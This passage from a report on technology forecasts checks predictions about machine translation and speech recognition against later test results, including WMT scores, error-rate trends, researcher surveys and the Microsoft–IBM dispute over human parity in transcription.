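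| English into Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

In the two language pairs scored under MQM, the human translation scored higher than the machines from Japanese into Chinese and tied with two of them from English into Korean. The Japanese–Chinese ranking was the reverse of the previous year's, but the texts had changed, and probably the translators too. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, neither the human translation nor any machine translation scored as high as ten points, and the systems often produced Swahili instead.

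Language size doesn't fully explain where people keep their lead over machines. Icelandic and Estonian fit the pattern of people staying ahead in small languages, but Japanese and Serbian don't. Some of the variation comes from the human translations used for comparison. Different sponsors paid for different languages, several agencies did the work, and the translations were not necessarily checked as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn document would be. "Better than the human reference" therefore means better than a commissioned professional translation of ordinary quality.

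The ratings also have flaws. A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the official raters had failed to flag nonexistent words and had marked correct passages as wrong. In the recheck, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still clearly beat the human translator. Passages that departed from the English and sounded completely natural were slightly more common in the human version, making up about 4.2% of its words compared with roughly 3.5% of Gemini's.

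Scores varied widely with the kind of text. In nine of the twelve pairs from English scored under ESA, the best system did worst on speech, where most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained recognition errors. The best system for Estonian averaged 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. Fiction had the highest scores in most pairs, the opposite of what Kurzweil's reservation about literature would suggest. But the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story that the organisers had not selected for difficulty, and raters who look for errors may give full marks to a correct translation with no style.

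For the 2026 test, the organisers gave systems an instruction with each document and graded them partly on whether they followed it. They also included web and software text whose formatting code systems had to keep intact. *North Small Translate* (2026) compares one strong model's errors on the 2024 and 2026 tests and describes the 2024 test as nearly solved for widely used languages. The raters and some details of the method changed between the two tests, so the size of the difference in errors is uncertain.

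In Kanojia and colleagues' recalculation of the 2026 human ratings, people who translated from scratch came first overall. This apparent reversal is weaker evidence than the 2025 results, because human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis, while many machines had scores from all 16. People had already won in 2025 in three of the six pairs with human translations: English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese.

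The 2026 ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. Human translators who started from a machine's draft ranked eighth when every passage counted equally, but second when every document did. Counting documents equally gives speech much more weight, because each spoken document was a single passage.

The AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the same human work differently, placing the edited machine drafts first and the translations from scratch in the middle of the table. The judge's developers suggested that it might reward extra polish or penalise departures from the structure of the original. The human ratings favour the second explanation. Anyone relying on the AI judge would have concluded that unaided human translators were now average.

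### How the forecasts did

Huang's forecast did not come true. In 2020 no general system translated speech as well as a competent human, and the gap seems to have narrowed since then but not closed. Figures from Kanojia and colleagues imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 79 points on spoken documents in 2026, against 83 for people translating from scratch. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of languages. It also favors the machines, because translating a recorded clip into text is easier than keeping up with a live conversation.

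Kurzweil's date and Translated's are still ahead, so neither gets an overall verdict, but results for particular languages are already in.

| Forecast | Languages and text | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: speech, by 2020 | Recorded speech | Not met |
| Kurzweil: human level, by 2029 | Mixed texts, English into Russian, Chinese, Czech, Serbian and Ukrainian; Czech into German | Reached in 2025, against commissioned translations |
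| Kurzweil: human level, by 2029 | Mixed texts, English into Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic; Japanese into Chinese | Not reached in the 2025 test |
| Kurzweil: human level, by 2029 | English into Maasai | No usable machine translation in 2025 |
| Translated: one second per word, by about 2028 | Written text in six western European languages | Machines ahead of human references in German and Spanish in 2024; editing time not yet due |

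Kurzweil's forecast seems to have effectively come true early for written text in widely used languages. If "human levels" covers every language with a written form, the forecast may not come true in time, because only three years remain to improve translation for languages such as Maasai.

Translated may be right that machine translation will match a professional's accuracy, but the average editing time could still stay well above the one second per word that the company forecast. A translator has to read even a flawless draft to confirm that it has no errors, and as errors become rarer, checking takes up a larger share of the total time.

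## Speech recognition: extrapolating the falling error rate

Word error rates in speech recognition fell so quickly in the 1980s and 1990s that researchers began to call the decline a law. Some extrapolated the trend over time, predicting that error rates would halve every two or three years. Progress on telephone conversations was much slower, and the error rate on one fixed set of calls took 13 years to fall by about half. Another researcher extrapolated from the amount of recorded speech a machine learns from, and his more pessimistic conclusion has held up better.

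### Halving every two years, or every three

The faster pace comes from a chapter by Zue, Cole and Ward in *Survey of the State of the Art in Human Language Technology* (Cole, Mariani and colleagues, 1995), a reference work with American and European government funding. They wrote that word error rates "continue to drop by a factor of 2 every two years", which would be a 32-fold reduction over ten years. They credited hidden Markov models (statistical models of speech that a computer can fit to recordings automatically), large shared collections of speech, common tests and faster computers.

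The sentence describes recent progress and is not a forecast, but readers could take "continue" to mean that the trend would last. The same chapter was much more cautious about difficult speech. The best systems got 0.3% of words wrong in strings of digits spoken over the telephone, when given the number of digits in advance, and 7.2% in sentences read aloud from business news. In spontaneous telephone conversations they recognised only about half the words. The chapter predicted that it would take "many years" before a machine could take unrestricted dictation from any speaker.

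Church (2004), in *Speech and Language Processing*, gave the slower pace, writing that error rates "are declining by 10× per decade", a halving time of almost exactly three years. His model was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing performance. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Church (2003) had already argued that speech research showed "consistent progress over decades". He also allowed that a field can swing back and forth, or that a fundamental change can make an old trend irrelevant. Assuming a 40-year cycle, he suggested that the 2010s would see a revival of rationalism, meaning a reliance on linguistic theory more than on data. Instead, the 2010s brought neural networks, which rely on data even more heavily.

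Neither claim specifies the kind of speech. Telephone conversation is a good test because it was still difficult in 2004 and researchers later reused the same recordings.

### What happened on the telephone

IBM's best system had a word error rate of 15.2% on telephone conversations in NIST's 2004 evaluation (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, 2006). Thirteen years later, IBM ran a new system on the same calls and got 8.0% (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017).

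Most published results from those years are for a different and easier set of calls, the Switchboard part of a test from 2000, in which paid volunteers discuss a set topic with a stranger. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reported 8.0% on those calls, and Microsoft reached 5.1% in 2017, during a contest over who had first matched human transcribers. Both extrapolations in the table start from 15.2% in 2004.

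| Year | Halving every two years | Tenfold a decade | Measured on the 2004 calls | Measured on Switchboard calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 15.2% | – |
| 2015 | 0.34% | 1.2% | about 11% (estimate) | 8.0% |
| 2017 | 0.17% | 0.76% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 2024 | 0.015% | 0.15% | – | 5.8% |

The 2015 estimate is based on one of the simpler models in IBM's 2017 paper, which happened to have the same 8.0% error rate on Switchboard as the complete 2015 system, and nearly the same rate on calls between friends and relatives. Its error rate on the 2004 calls was 11.0%. Comparing IBM's 8.0% in 2015 directly with its 15.2% in 2004 therefore overstates the improvement by about three points, because the 8.0% was measured on an easier test.

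By 2017 the measured error rate was about ten times what Church's pace implied and nearly fifty times what the two-year pace implied. The last figure in the table is Jurafsky and Martin's, for roughly the best systems of 2023 and 2024. It's slightly higher than Microsoft's, but the systems and scoring details differ, so it isn't evidence that machines got worse. Even an error rate of 4% in 2024 would have been about 26 times what the tenfold pace implied.

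Both forecasts are also too optimistic if they start from 1995, when a good system had an error rate of 43% on Switchboard. Halving every two years would have brought that down to 1.9% by 2004, and a tenfold fall per decade would have brought it to 5.4%. The actual rate in 2004 was 15.2%, which implies a halving time of about six years, although the two tests used different calls. So when Church published the tenfold pace, it was already about twice as fast as actual progress on telephone speech.

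Both trend forecasts were **not met**, and both were too optimistic.

### Fast years and changes of test

Informed people had reasons to expect such short halving times. The best error rate on the calls from NIST's 2003 test fell from 20.4% to 16.1% in a single year, as Chen and colleagues describe. If that had continued, the rate would have halved every 2.9 years, almost exactly the pace Church proposed that year. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports an even larger relative fall of 22.8% in one year for a rival team. A few years earlier, the lowest error rate on broadcast news had fallen from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

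IBM's year of rapid progress depended partly on a tenfold increase in training data. The team went from a few hundred hours of transcribed speech to 2,100, because the US government had paid for thousands of new calls. Continuing to increase the data tenfold each year would have required 21,000 hours the next year and 210,000 the year after.

The tests also kept changing. NIST's chart of its evaluations from 1988 to 2003 begins with read speech and vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and then 20,000 words. Later tests added varied microphones, background noise, news broadcasts and conversation. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone calls and news until 2004, then only on meetings in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. The official series on English telephone calls therefore stopped right after one of its best years. Researchers had good reasons for moving on. Huang, Baker and Reddy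 (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, say that progress itself led the field to harder tasks.

Researchers tend to start reporting error rates on a task when the rate is high and improvements come easily, and to stop once improvements become small or hard to achieve. This makes error rates look as if they fall faster than they do, because a chart of many such tasks consists mostly of steep lines. A halving time read off those lines measures how quickly researchers improve on a fairly new problem, and is a poor guide to the next twenty years of an old one.

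Error rates on telephone speech fell quickly for a second time when deep neural networks replaced the older statistical models of sound. Early in the 2010s, several groups still had error rates of 12 to 15% on the Switchboard calls. IBM's error rate then fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 5.5% in 2017, again a halving time of just over three years. Over the whole period from 2000 to 2017, however, the best error rate on those calls fell from 19.3% to 5.1%, a halving time of nearly nine years. The tenfold pace describes the fast periods fairly well, but a long forecast also has to allow for slow ones.

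### Moore's forecast in hours of speech

Researchers in the 1990s liked to say "There's no data like more data". Roger Moore, whose timeline includes Huang's forecast about speech translation, asked how much data would be enough. He gave a first answer in *There's No Data Like More Data* (Moore, 2001) and a fuller one in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (Moore, 2003).

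Moore took results from another team, which had trained broadcast-news systems on increasing amounts of speech. He plotted word error rate against the logarithm of hours of training speech, and the points fell close to straight lines. On such a line, each tenfold increase in data removes the same number of percentage points. He extended the lines until they approached zero, which took 600,000 to 800,000 hours on the results from one of the team's papers and 3 to 10 million hours on those from another.

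He compared these amounts with how much speech people hear. An adult who spends two hours a day listening to conversation and 3.7 hours on radio or television hears about 2,000 hours of speech a year. By his rough estimates, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A machine with a ten-year-old's experience would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong, and near-perfect recognition would require between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that more data alone would not bring machines close to human performance, and that researchers needed methods that would change the slope of the line.

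A straight line is only one way to extend the data. The following comparison is not in Moore's paper, but it uses two of his figures, for a system that learned from transcribed speech: 20.7% at 33 hours and 18.0% at 123 hours. The straight line through them is:

error = 18.0 − 4.73 × log10(hours / 123)

A power law, in which each tenfold increase in data removes the same *proportion* of the errors, also passes through both points:

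error = 18.0 × (hours / 123)^(−0.106)

| Training hours | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| 123 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| 680,000 | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| 5,000,000 | below zero | 5.8% |

At 1,000 hours, eight times as much data as the larger system had, the curves differ by less than one percentage point. At 680,000 hours, the straight line predicts almost perfect speech recognition, while the power law predicts mediocre performance. The straight line reaches a 1% error rate at about 490,000 hours, and the power law at about 80 trillion.

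The straight line must fail eventually, because the error rate cannot fall below zero. The improvement was already slowing in the data. For each tenfold increase in training hours, the error rate fell by 8.3 points between 1 and 33 hours, 5.2 points between 33 and 67 hours, and 4.2 points between 67 and 123 hours. Moore's estimates of the hours required were therefore probably far too low, which strengthens his conclusion.

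### Training on 680,000 hours

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web. That much data would have seemed absurd in 2003, and it falls within Moore's lower range for near-zero error. OpenAI reported that the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 2.7% on clearly recorded audiobooks and 13.8% on Switchboard calls.

Those results can't fairly be counted as support for either curve. Moore's figures came from systems trained and tested on broadcast news. Whisper was trained on audio from the web in nearly a hundred languages, and about a third of its training hours were for languages other than English or for translation into English. OpenAI also tested it on datasets it had not been trained on, which is harder. But clear audiobooks are easier to transcribe than most news broadcasts, and Whisper used a kind of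 neural network that did not exist in 2003.

OpenAI's experiments with smaller amounts of data make a better comparison, because the model and the tests stayed the same. Increasing the training data from about 54,000 hours to the full 680,000 lowered the average English error rate by only about one percentage point, to roughly 10%. The slope of the straight line above implies a drop of about five points, and the power law implies between two and three. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the reason may be that the model was too small to use all the data. A later version, Whisper large-v3, was trained on about five million hours, four million of them with transcripts produced by its predecessor. It made 10 to 20% fewer errors than its predecessor.

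The telephone results support the other half of Moore's argument, that better methods would matter more. IBM trained its 2004 system on about 2,100 hours of transcribed calls and its 2017 system on 1,975, yet the error rate on the 2004 calls nearly halved. The improvement came mainly from far more computing and from neural networks that modeled both the sounds and the likely sequences of words. In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM thought that reaching human accuracy would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Two years later, with the same number of hours, they had cut their error rate on Switchboard from 8.0% to 5.5%, within half a point of the best human transcriber IBM tested.

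Moore's main forecast, that simply adding data would not be enough, was **met**.

### Error rates by type of speech

The table compares error rates from the mid-1990s with recent ones. The recent figures are Jurafsky and Martin's for 2023 and 2024, except the one for calls between friends and relatives, which is IBM's from 2017.

| Type of speech | Mid-1990s | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | 7.2% (business news) | 1.4% (clear audiobooks) |
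| Telephone, strangers | 43% | 5.8% |
| Telephone, friends and relatives | – | 10.3% |
| Business meetings | – | 11% |

The error rate on read speech has barely any room left to fall. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, a website that tracks test results, put modern systems at 1.5 to 2% on clear audiobooks in April 2026 and called that test effectively solved. Even so, the rate took an average of nearly 13 years to halve as it fell from 7.2% on news in 1994 to 1.4% on audiobooks thirty years later, ignoring the difference between the two kinds of material. On telephone calls between strangers, it fell from 43% to 5.8% in about 29 years, halving about every ten years.

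Conversation is harder partly because people interrupt themselves, repeat words and abandon sentences. They also speak more casually to relatives than to strangers, which makes transcription harder still. IBM's best human transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on calls between strangers and 6.8% on calls between friends and relatives, while IBM's system went from 5.5% to 10.3%. Saon and colleagues offered two further explanations for the system's increase. Almost all of its training data consisted of calls between strangers, and 36 of the 40 people in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training recordings. That overlap made its Switchboard score better than a new customer could expect.

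Szymanski, Zelasko and colleagues (2020) had similar doubts about very low published error rates and tested three commercial systems on real, spontaneous conversations. For anyone choosing a product, an error rate measured on recordings like their own is more useful than a record-low error rate on Switchboard.

### Mistakes in the transcripts

Mistakes in the reference transcript put a floor under the measured error rate, and they hide progress well before a machine reaches that floor. If transcribers get a share r of the words wrong, and the machine independently gets a share e wrong, the measured error rate is approximately:

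measured rate = e + r − e × r

Suppose the reference transcript used to score a machine has an error rate of 2%. If the machine's true error rate halves from 5% to 2.5%, its measured rate falls only from 6.9% to about 4.5%. These figures ignore the rare cases in which the machine and the transcript make the same mistake.

Even inconsistent punctuation can noticeably change the error rate. Saon and colleagues found that some reference transcripts wrote initials with full stops ("T. V.") and others without. When they removed the full stops from both the references and their system's output, the error rate on one set of calls fell from 8.0% to 7.1%, so full stops alone had accounted for more than a tenth of the errors. The change made no difference on the Switchboard calls.

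The same researchers paid for a careful human transcription of the test calls. Three experienced transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, taking 12 to 14 minutes for each minute of speech, and a fourth person checked their work. Their transcripts still differed from the official Switchboard transcript in 5.1 to 5.6% of words. Some of these differences were the new transcribers' mistakes, and some were probably errors in the official transcript. Others have no right answer. The most common substitution was between "oh" and a hesitation sound such as "uh", which can be impossible to tell apart on a telephone line.

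A machine can get below this kind of floor by learning the transcribers' habits. If the people who wrote its training transcripts followed the same rules as those who wrote the test transcripts, it can learn which grunts to include. A general-purpose system like Whisper has not had that training, so part of the gap between its 13.8% error rate on Switchboard and IBM's 5.5% may come from transcription conventions rather than misrecognized words.

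Church's forecast looks considerably better if the error rate has a floor. In 2015, IBM's researchers used 4% as their estimate of human error on Switchboard. If that was also the floor, the part of the error rate above it fell from 15.3 points in 2000 to 1.1 points in 2017, halving about every four and a half years. But Church's claim was about the whole error rate, and choosing a floor afterwards can make almost any forecast of steady decline look right. The forecast error rates also became too low for the tests to measure. If the error rate on telephone calls had fallen tenfold per decade, it would have reached 0.15% in 2024, or about one word in 650. To confirm that, NIST would have needed transcripts with fewer mistakes than its best human transcribers could produce.

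## Speech recognition: dates set for human-level transcription

Many forecasters named a year for human-level speech recognition without extending a trend line. Speech researchers surveyed in 1997 gave a median date of 2020. In December 2015 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, gave almost the same date, and ten months later Microsoft announced that it had matched professional transcribers. The claim was true for recorded telephone calls between strangers, if the professionals worked as they normally do. On many other kinds of speech, people still made fewer mistakes than machines several years after 2020.

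### Five surveys of speech researchers

Since 1997, attendees of the Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU) research workshop have answered a questionnaire every six years about possible developments in their field. For each development, they give the year they think it happened or will happen, or answer "never". The first questionnaire had 12 statements and the latest had 30. One of the original 12 was "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the results of all five surveys.

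| Survey | Respondents | Median date, original 12 statements | Median date, human accuracy | "Never", human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 (13 years ahead) | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 (17 years ahead) | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 (19 years ahead) | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 (10 years ahead) | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 (9 years ahead) | 2030 | 0% |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median date respondents gave for human accuracy moved fifteen years later. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future seemed "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". By 2015, respondents had seen Apple's Siri and the early success of deep neural networks, and the median moved earlier, to 2030.

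The last two surveys had far fewer respondents, so small shifts in their results mean little. Some answers were probably jokes, such as one 2003 respondent's prediction of human accuracy in the year 3827, but extreme answers barely move a median.

The first results were so gloomy that the attendees agreed not to publish them, fearing the effect on funding agencies. Moore published them in 2005, together with the second survey. Anyone following the field in 1998 could therefore read companies' forecasts but not these more cautious ones.

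The 1997 median looks good in hindsight. The best machines then got 43% of words wrong on telephone calls between strangers, and the usual estimate for people was 4%. To close that gap by 2020, the error rate had to halve about every 6.7 years. It actually fell from 43% in 1995 to 5.1% in 2017, halving about every seven years. The respondents came much closer to that pace than the researchers who extrapolated a halving every two or three years.

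### Early on products, late on methods

The survey asked when something would happen, not whether it would happen by a deadline, so a median date can be too early or too late. The table gives the median dates for statements whose outcome is at least partly known.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
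| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| TV captioning is automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Courts, parliaments and inquiries are transcribed automatically | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Most systems have abandoned n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Most systems have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |

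Microsoft built dictation into Windows Vista, which it launched in January 2007. That was seven years later than the 1997 median forecast of 2000 and three years earlier than the 2003 median forecast of 2010. Respondents in 2009 still put the event six years away, probably because they were counting only dictation that people would want to use.

Voice recognition in the home also arrived later than forecast in 1997 and 2003. Amazon put its Echo speaker on general sale in 2015, and Moore and Marxer treat home voice recognition as a reality by 2021.

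The first three dates for television captions were too early, since respondents in 2021 expected to wait another four years. The date they gave has now passed, but their forecast is **too vague to judge** because the survey statement doesn't specify what share of programmes would count as "pervasive". Judging by the 2021 responses, the 1997 and 2003 forecasts that machines would be transcribing courts and parliaments by 2020 were **not met**. In their 2016 paper on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer explain that this use is difficult because the transcripts have to be highly reliable.

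Factors other than accuracy also held back speech recognition. In 1997 the median respondent expected that by 2007 people would book most flights by talking to a machine on the telephone. By 2015, 41% thought this would never happen, and some pointed out that booking on the web was easier.

The researchers were much too pessimistic about methods. In 2003 nearly every speech recogniser relied on an n-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it, using counts from a large body of text. Among respondents, 47% said that most systems would never completely abandon these models. The median answer was 2100, mainly because of that 47%. "Never" counts as later than any date, so the median fell among the latest years that anybody named, and about 94% of those who named a year chose 2100 or earlier.

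Microsoft's and IBM's record-setting systems of 2017 still used n-grams alongside neural networks. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, used neither n-grams nor hidden Markov models, and most leading systems now use neither. Counting every system in use would be difficult, but the 2003 median forecast was probably wrong by more than seventy years.

Some of the field's leading researchers had made the same mistake. According to Moore's timeline, Dennis Klatt of MIT confided in 1987 that connectionism, the study of neural networks, would lead nowhere. In 1996 Fred Jelinek, who had led IBM's speech research, thought it "quite probable" that hidden Markov models were like the wheel, a perfect machine for the task. Both men knew the existing methods well but did not foresee their replacement.

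### Kurzweil's dictation and Gates's searches

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition". In the 2003 survey, 47% of the researchers said this would never come true, and in 2009, 56% said so. The forecast was **not met**, and the researchers had judged its prospects much more accurately than Kurzweil.

Speech recognition might have failed even if it had been very accurate. In 2007 the magazine *PC Advisor* listed it among the worst technologies of all time, arguing that 99% accuracy still leaves many errors to correct and that talking to a computer in public can be embarrassing or rude. One survey respondent added that many people are not good at composing clear sentences aloud.

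Moore records three forecasts that Bill Gates made while Microsoft was developing speech products. In March 2004 Gates said that "within 10 years speech will be in every device". This came true only if "every device" is read narrowly. Speech recognition was a standard feature of smartphones by 2014, but the median respondent to the 2015 survey did not expect it on *all* mobile devices until 2020.

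In February 2005 Bill Gates said that Microsoft would "surprise people a bit" with its speech recognition, a forecast too vague to judge. The next year, in a demonstration to financial analysts, a Microsoft manager dictated "Dear Mom" and the software wrote "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all".

Gates made his clearest forecast in February 2008, when he expected people to do more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. This **did not happen**. In the 2015 survey, two years after the deadline, 44% of the researchers thought that speech would never replace typed web searches, and the median predicted date was 2061.

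### Huang's date and Microsoft's announcement

Huang was closer to the research than Kurzweil or Gates, and his forecasts were about accuracy itself. In the abstract of his Purdue University talk *Progress and Impact of Understanding Spoken Language*, Huang (2015) wrote that computers were "likely only a few years away" from human parity. In December 2015, he said that computers would understand spoken words as well as people do "in the next four to five years", as quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft built technology that's better than a human at understanding a conversation* (2016).

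Moore's timeline gives a different version for the same month, in which Huang says computers are less than five years from understanding people "perfectly". People make mistakes too, so a machine can match them without being perfect. If this was the same remark, the retelling changed a forecast of reaching a certain accuracy into a forecast of eliminating errors, as had happened with Dostert's forecast.

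In January 2016 Huang shortened his estimate to three years. He now limited the forecast to transcribing words correctly, adding that "understanding is a different story".

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that it had "reached human parity", at least two years before either date. Harry Shum, who ran the company's AI research, said that five years earlier he would not have thought it possible. Huang said in Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016) that he, too, had "totally underestimated" how far the field would advance during his career.

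In the 1990s, machines were still far behind people at transcribing speech. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compared the best published results for each and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors. On recordings of business news read aloud, groups of three listeners who settled disagreements by vote got less than 1% of words wrong with every microphone tested. The best machine got 6.6% wrong with a microphone close to the speaker's mouth and about 24% wrong with a cheap one.

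Lippmann also described an experiment that isolated the effect of speaking style by having people hold spontaneous conversations and then read the transcripts aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the same words read aloud. Telephone conversation was therefore a hard test, which is partly why matching human accuracy on it seemed so impressive.

### How accurate are people?

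Microsoft and IBM both used the NIST test from 2000. Half of it is Switchboard calls between strangers, and the other half is CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Lippmann's figures come from different Switchboard calls.

| Study | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippmann, 1997 | 43% | 4% | – | – |
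| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft, 2017 | 5.1% | – | – | – |

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured human error by adding the recordings to a batch that an outside company was transcribing for Microsoft. The transcribers did not know about the experiment. One person typed each segment from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the transcript. Like the machine, they heard short segments with only one side of the conversation.

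On Switchboard, Microsoft's system made about 21 fewer errors than human transcribers over 21,400 words. Microsoft tested the difference and found that it was not statistically significant, so the company could fairly claim "parity" but not that its system was "better than a human".

IBM's researchers suspected that 5.9% was too high an error rate for people, because the figure in common use was 4%. Lippmann had taken that older figure from a personal communication, and Microsoft's team could not find any data behind it. But the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies recordings to researchers, had found that transcribers of similar calls disagreed with one another on 4.1 to 4.5% of words when working very carefully and on 9.6% when working quickly.

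IBM hired a transcription company to transcribe the test recordings as accurately as possible, and the result was much better than Microsoft's, especially on CallHome. Microsoft's reply, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), lists the differences. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, had good records on earlier projects and had studied the conventions used in the official transcripts. They could apparently hear whole conversations, which helps with unfamiliar names. IBM's headline figure came from the transcriber who scored best on the test.

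IBM's transcribers also spent far more time than usual, 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. The Xconomy journalist timed himself transcribing his interview with Huang and needed 2.6 minutes per minute of speech.

The transcribers differed most in how often they left out short words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. The ten words each omitted most often account for about a third of the gap between the 11.3% and 6.8% error rates. Professional transcribers may drop such words because most customers don't miss them, but each omission counts as an error.

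The right standard depends on the forecast. The ASRU statement refers to the average individual transcriber, so the error rates that Saon and colleagues give for each person's unchecked work are a better comparison than IBM's best performer or a checked transcript. The three transcribers averaged 5.7% on Switchboard, slightly worse than IBM's machine at 5.5%. On CallHome they averaged 7.9%, and even the least accurate, at 8.7%, clearly beat the machine's 10.3%. By this standard, machines had matched people on calls between strangers by early 2017, but not on calls between friends and relatives.

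Saon and colleagues also objected to the parity claim because most of the Switchboard speakers appeared in the machines' training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked the four who did not. Microsoft's machine had an error rate of 7.5% on those four, compared with 5.9% on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, also did worse on the four, at 7.7% compared with 6.0%, so the four were apparently just harder to understand. This answers the objection well, although four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage.

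People and machines also made similar mistakes. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, beside the correct text. The visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The main exception was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh", which could turn a hesitation into a yes in a record of testimony.

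In August 2017 Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best human transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reasonably concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort. However, they tested the new system only on Switchboard, dropping CallHome, the half of the test on which IBM had found people far ahead.

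### Accents, noise and invented sentences

A month after the 2016 announcement, Huang told Xconomy that even the human-parity system "performs badly" in a room with several speakers, distant microphones and background noise. He declined to predict when that would change. In 2017 Microsoft listed noisy rooms, accented speech and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

By the dates Huang had given, commercial products were still far from human parity on ordinary interviews. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was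 just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation than with grammar or vocabulary.

Accuracy has improved since then. Jurafsky and Martin give a machine error rate of 16.2%, from about 2023 or 2024, for interviews with speakers of African American English. People seem to do much better on similar material. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites estimated error rates of 1.3 to 6.3% for human transcribers on English broadcasts, interviews and meetings. Jurafsky and Martin's machine error rates for business meetings (11%) and dinner parties (25.5%) are also well above that range. The recordings differ, so these comparisons are rough, but the gaps are too large to dismiss. More recent evidence is less direct, but the automatic transcripts used in the 2025 translation competition still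 contained recognition errors.

Newer systems have also introduced a mistake that careful transcribers rarely make, adding whole phrases or sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained such additions. Of these additions, 38% included harmful content, such as violence or false claims about people. They were more common when speakers paused for a long time, as people with aphasia often do.

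This problem barely affects the word error rate. If each recording has 30 words and the system adds ten made-up words to one recording in a hundred, that is ten errors per 3,000 words, or a third of a percentage point. A system could therefore have a lower error rate than a person and still be less safe to use for medical notes or court records.

Huang's forecasts of December 2015 and January 2016 came true only in a narrow sense. Machines matched ordinary professional transcribers on telephone calls between strangers well before his dates, but someone reading his remarks would have expected machines to cope with accents and noisy rooms too. The same is true of the 1997 survey's date of 2020. The later surveys' dates of 2030 and 2035 were more than a decade too late for calls between strangers. It is too early to judge them for everyday speech, because neither date has passed.

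## Machines that read print and handwriting

Companies have sold optical character recognition (OCR) machines, which read text, since the 1950s. In 1961, a US government survey described part of the problem as already solved "in principle". Such claims were usually right about clean print in a familiar typeface, but poor copies and handwriting took decades longer. OCR's promoters advertised accuracy as high as 99.999%, which was possible because a reading machine can leave difficult characters for a person to type.

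### A page reader for Russian

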